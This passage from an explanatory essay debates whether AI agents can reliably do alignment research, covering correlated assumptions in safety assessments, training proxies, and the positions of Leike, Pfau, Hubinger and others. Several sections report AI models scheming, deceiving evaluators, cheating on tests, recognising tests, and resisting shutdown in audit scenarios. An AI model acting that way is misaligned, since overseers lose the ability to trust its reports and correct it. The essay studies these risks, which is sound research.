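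Bowkis and colleagues describe this as a chain. Agent N and human researchers study how to align its successor, Agent N+1. They end with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own). A good assessment has to be calibrated, so that about 1% of the agents given a 1% chance of scheming really are scheming, and it has to show a low risk before anyone deploys the agent. Agent N+1 then helps to assess Agent N+2.

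Bowkis and colleagues argue that, under this plan, even honest agents could produce an assessment that convinces everyone but is wrong, leading people to deploy a scheming agent they believe is safe. They set aside two obvious ways the plan could fail, which are that Agent N sabotages the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next agent.

In research that makes models more capable, developers can train a model, run a benchmark and find out within days whether an idea worked. Safety researchers can't wait to see whether a powerful system does serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about that system. That judgement is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Work that seems well defined also requires this kind of judgement. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide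 which behaviours to look for, how to set up each scene, how to read the transcript and what to report.

People make these judgements badly too, so Bowkis and colleagues need reasons to think that agents' errors will be harder to catch. One is that training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve. Suppose a set of research reports contains ten errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and ten of a kind they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers will find about ten of the twenty. Training that penalises the errors they find might leave one of the first kind and nine of the second. Reviewers would then find about two, which looks like a fivefold improvement, but the number they miss would have fallen only from ten to about eight.

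Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and that reviewers therefore don't look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", from which the tested model could infer that it is being tested. A reviewer who knew to look for this would catch it, but models can recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so they might also recognise a test from clues that no reviewer would think to check. And a solution for a system much smarter than people might rest on concepts that people can't follow, in which case they couldn't identify an error even if they knew where it was.

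Agents can write far more research than people can read, so reviewers will feel pressure to hurry. Agents may also start to design the measures of success. If one of those measures has a hidden flaw, every later study that tries to improve the score will inherit it.

### Ten studies with one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose the software company wants to know whether its next code reviewer will honestly report the bugs it finds in long changes, and initially puts the chance at 50%. Its agents then produce ten studies, and each result is twice as likely if the reviewer is honest as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, together they multiply the odds of honesty by 2^10, or 1,024, and the chance that the reviewer is dishonest falls to about 0.1%.

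But all ten studies used bugs that engineers had planted, and assumed that the reviewer treats these like real ones. Suppose that after reading everything, the company still sees a 10% chance that this assumption is false. In that case the studies tell it nothing, and the chance of dishonesty is still 50%. The overall chance is then

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 5%

This is fifty times the first estimate, although no study contained a mistake. A hundred more studies with planted bugs would not bring the figure below 5%, because they all share the same assumption. An error shared by all the company's engineers would similarly limit what it could learn by hiring more of them.

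Bowkis and colleagues worry about assumptions that nobody notices, whereas anyone who read the ten studies would notice the planted bugs. Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to share such assumptions, and so will people who learned their methods from one another. The links between studies can also change suddenly. For example, if a new agent becomes able to influence its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't will fail together. Choosing a few key studies would make the links easier to follow, but then the company would have to trust whoever chose them.

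The debate and decomposition methods don't yet solve this. They can divide an assessment into smaller questions, but some of those, such as how well experimental results from a small model apply to a large one, will still need judgement. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the assessment is useful if each smaller question is easier to judge than the original. Combining the answers is harder, because they are probabilities that depend on one another. Irving, Shah and Hubinger had found the same problem in learning the prior.

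In many sciences, later work exposes errors of this kind, as it did with the aether. This has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In AI safety, there could be no clear sign that an assessment was wrong until the harm it was supposed to rule out happens.

### True tasks and training proxies

If people can't judge this work reliably, developers could train agents on similar work that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues call the work developers want done the "true task" and the substitute a "training proxy". In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and anyone can check those predictions by running the tests.

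An agent that gets good at the proxy may have learned a lot about why models behave as they do, which could help it design new experiments. But it may have learned only how models behave in those particular tests. If a model passes the tests by recognising that they are tests, an agent that predicts its answers perfectly will predict that it passes, and training will reward that prediction despite the flaw in the tests.

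To find out which of these happened, a developer would have to compare agents' scores on the proxy with the quality of the experiments they design. Nobody can measure that quality, since the proxy was used because people can't judge such experiments. For example, the software company could train two agents that predict the results of its planted-bug tests equally well. One might then design a test that exposes a dishonest reviewer, and the other a test with the same blind spot as before. Both designs would look plausible to the company, so it couldn't tell which was better.

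The term λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound presents the same obstacle, because nobody can estimate it without correct labels from the target. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways around this obstacle. Researchers could learn enough about how training generalises to predict the result without measuring it, or they could improve people's ability to judge the true task, for example through debate. If the second worked, developers could train on the true task directly, although it might take fewer resources to train on the proxy and use the better judgements only to check the result.

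### Leike's case for a human-level researcher

Leike, now at Anthropic, drew a more hopeful conclusion in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He had been nervous a year earlier, when the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning deceived people and cheated on tests. By the end of 2025 he thought developers had shown they could manage such problems.

His main evidence comes from automated auditing. One model generates situations that might lead the tested model to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and another model judges what it does. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved better still. Models from OpenAI and Google improved over the same period. Simple remedies worked well. For example, after Anthropic added some training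 examples aimed at agents that turn against their users, this behaviour almost disappeared, starting with Sonnet 4.5.

Leike called auditing "very imperfect", and a reader asked whether training might be removing the visible symptoms and leaving something worse underneath. Leike replied that he would be sceptical too if auditing were the only evidence, but he also relied on fixed tests, tools for looking inside models, investigations by researchers, and the experience of millions of daily users. An obvious failure would probably show up in at least one of these sources, but a failure that neither users nor researchers know how to recognise could go undetected in all of them.

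He acknowledged that the evidence comes from current models, whose output people can still read and understand, and described this as doing alignment "on easy mode". His team worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit much from reasoning, so methods meant to improve reasoning didn't help.

But Leike thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. In his view, people will be able to follow the model's work because alignment research is their own field, and if they could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, the model can too.

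Leike also thinks that much of this work doesn't need good judgement on fuzzy questions. Weak-to-strong training, unsupervised elicitation, debate and audits all have numerical measures of progress. Where models choose experiments badly, developers could let them try many, pick out the few with interesting results, and have the models repeat those many times. Deciding what to try took only a small part of his team's time, so automating the engineering alone would help a great deal.

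Some later results support him. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The nine agents that worked on weak-to-strong training had also done far better than two people. But in both cases, someone had already decided what to measure. A reader of Leike's post objected that a score such as the performance gap recovered doesn't capture the hard problem it stands for, even if anyone can compute it. The agents' success shows that they can find better methods once they have such a score, but not that they could assess whether a new system is safe.

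### The exchange with Pfau

Pfau, one of the authors with Bowkis, raised three objections under Leike's post, and Leike answered each of them.

Pfau's first point was that science is reliable because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model do most of the research, they will share their mistakes, and nobody will be able to correct them. Leike agreed that this was a worry. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for a while, and thought they could then tell the models to avoid the errors they find. This would work for mistakes peculiar to the models, but not for mistakes the models learned from people, since the evaluators would make them too.

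Pfau also argued that developers can't separate the fuzzy judgements from the rest of the work and check them, because an agent that writes research code makes dozens of small judgements about what to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike answered that most of these don't matter much. That seems right for most plots, but in Owen and Bye's test, one small choice, leaving the reruns out of a write-up, made a failed project look like a success.

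The third objection was that models' judgement may get worse as they move beyond what people can do. Much human writing pairs checkable work with good explanations, such as the proofs mathematicians write up for each other. No such writing exists for work beyond human ability, so training there would depend more on what judges happen to prefer. Leike replied that a human-level researcher doesn't have to go much beyond human ability, that developers can collect examples from real alignment researchers, and that the question of how to go further could be left to the automated researcher.

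Examples from real researchers will also contain any mistakes those researchers share. The 77% agreement in *TASTE* can't reveal such mistakes, because a shared mistake would raise the figure.

Pfau added that an automated researcher might read and write as much in a week as a person does in years, and so develop intuitions it can't put into words about what is worth trying. Experienced scientists already have similar intuitions. Developers would then have to either rely on judgement that nobody understands to direct the research, or give up much of the speed that made automation attractive.

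### How science manages without an answer key

Science has repeatedly reached truths that nobody could have confirmed beforehand, so its methods might also help train AI models. Evan Hubinger considered several, including judging ideas by outcomes, such as whether they solve a practical problem or correctly predict an experiment. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks similarly rewards models for outcomes. But fields such as philosophy advance without experiments, so outcomes can't fully explain how people discover truths. Rewarding outcomes also encourages people to find things out, but not necessarily to tell anyone.

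Peer review corresponds to training a model against a judge. Hubinger put debate in the same category and was sceptical of both, because he thought pressure to please reviewers had led researchers in several sciences to publish results that don't hold up. He put more weight on scientists who care about a problem, work on it for years and share what they find. A model would do the equivalent by thinking about a question for a long time and then learning from its own conclusions.

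His other favourite was markets, which can reward people for backing a good idea long before it makes money. Developers could train one model to forecast outcomes and reward a second model for ideas that change the forecasts. In the software company's case, the second model would earn a reward for arguing that a design will cause trouble as soon as its argument changed a good forecaster's estimate, years before any trouble arrived.

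A forecaster still has to learn from some outcomes. One reader, who researches such markets for mathematics, expected that without any outcomes the models could settle on a consistent but false picture. This reader thought a small share of testable questions might prevent that, but had not yet tried it. Another asked how any of these methods would produce progress in philosophy. A third doubted that science rewards honesty, and had watched colleagues learn to oversell their work.

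The comparison with science therefore only partly answers Bowkis and colleagues. Safety researchers can test some of their forecasts by running experiments on current models. But they have no results for the case that matters most, which is what a much more capable system does when it has the chance to cause serious harm.

### Trusting behaviour to generalise

Others expect reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of tasks, most of them verifiable, to be enough to make models good at the rest as well. Models already write well, for example, even though nobody has a formula for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for this view.

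Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so developers can use human feedback to train models to write. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people systematically misjudge. The improvement METR found on hard-to-score tasks is better evidence for Amodei's side, because it shows that models improved on more than verifiable work. But METR's staff could score those tasks, so this evidence also comes from D.

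Skill and honesty may also generalise differently. A model could become an excellent judge of safety research and still tell its evaluators what they want to hear. Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, doubts that good behaviour will carry over as Amodei expects, partly because of Sparrow's racist poems. That failure was easy to see, and developers could have corrected it with more training, as Anthropic later did with its own models. But it suggests that good behaviour may fail to carry over on the first attempt in a new setting, before anyone has had the chance to correct it.

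In the most dangerous situations, developers may get only one attempt. Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test a system where its failures do little harm, and it then has to behave well where a failure could be irreversible. Leike's method finds a problem in one model and trains it away in the next, so it depends on every failure being small enough to recover from.

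Many people in this dispute accept the same facts about current models. Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are easy to catch. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models pretty well aligned.

Optimists about automated safety research point out that audits are improving, that developers have easily corrected known failures, and that AI agents have beaten people at measurable safety problems. This evidence all concerns failures that somebody could see. Skeptics cite errors that researchers have caught in AI-written work, past cases in which experts shared the same mistake, and the lack of any method that has worked where human judgement is systematically flawed. They have no example of a catastrophically wrong safety assessment, and people would not have noticed the kind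 of errors they worry about.

Some of this can be tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking research projects that people finished after a model's training data ends, giving an agent the notes from partway through, and comparing its conclusions with what the researchers found. The judgement was hard when the researchers made it, but the answer is now known. They also suggest having agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies that people can read properly, and scoring these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have fewer links between studies to keep track of. However, if the original conclusions were wrong, the highest-scoring studies would be those that reproduced the mistake.
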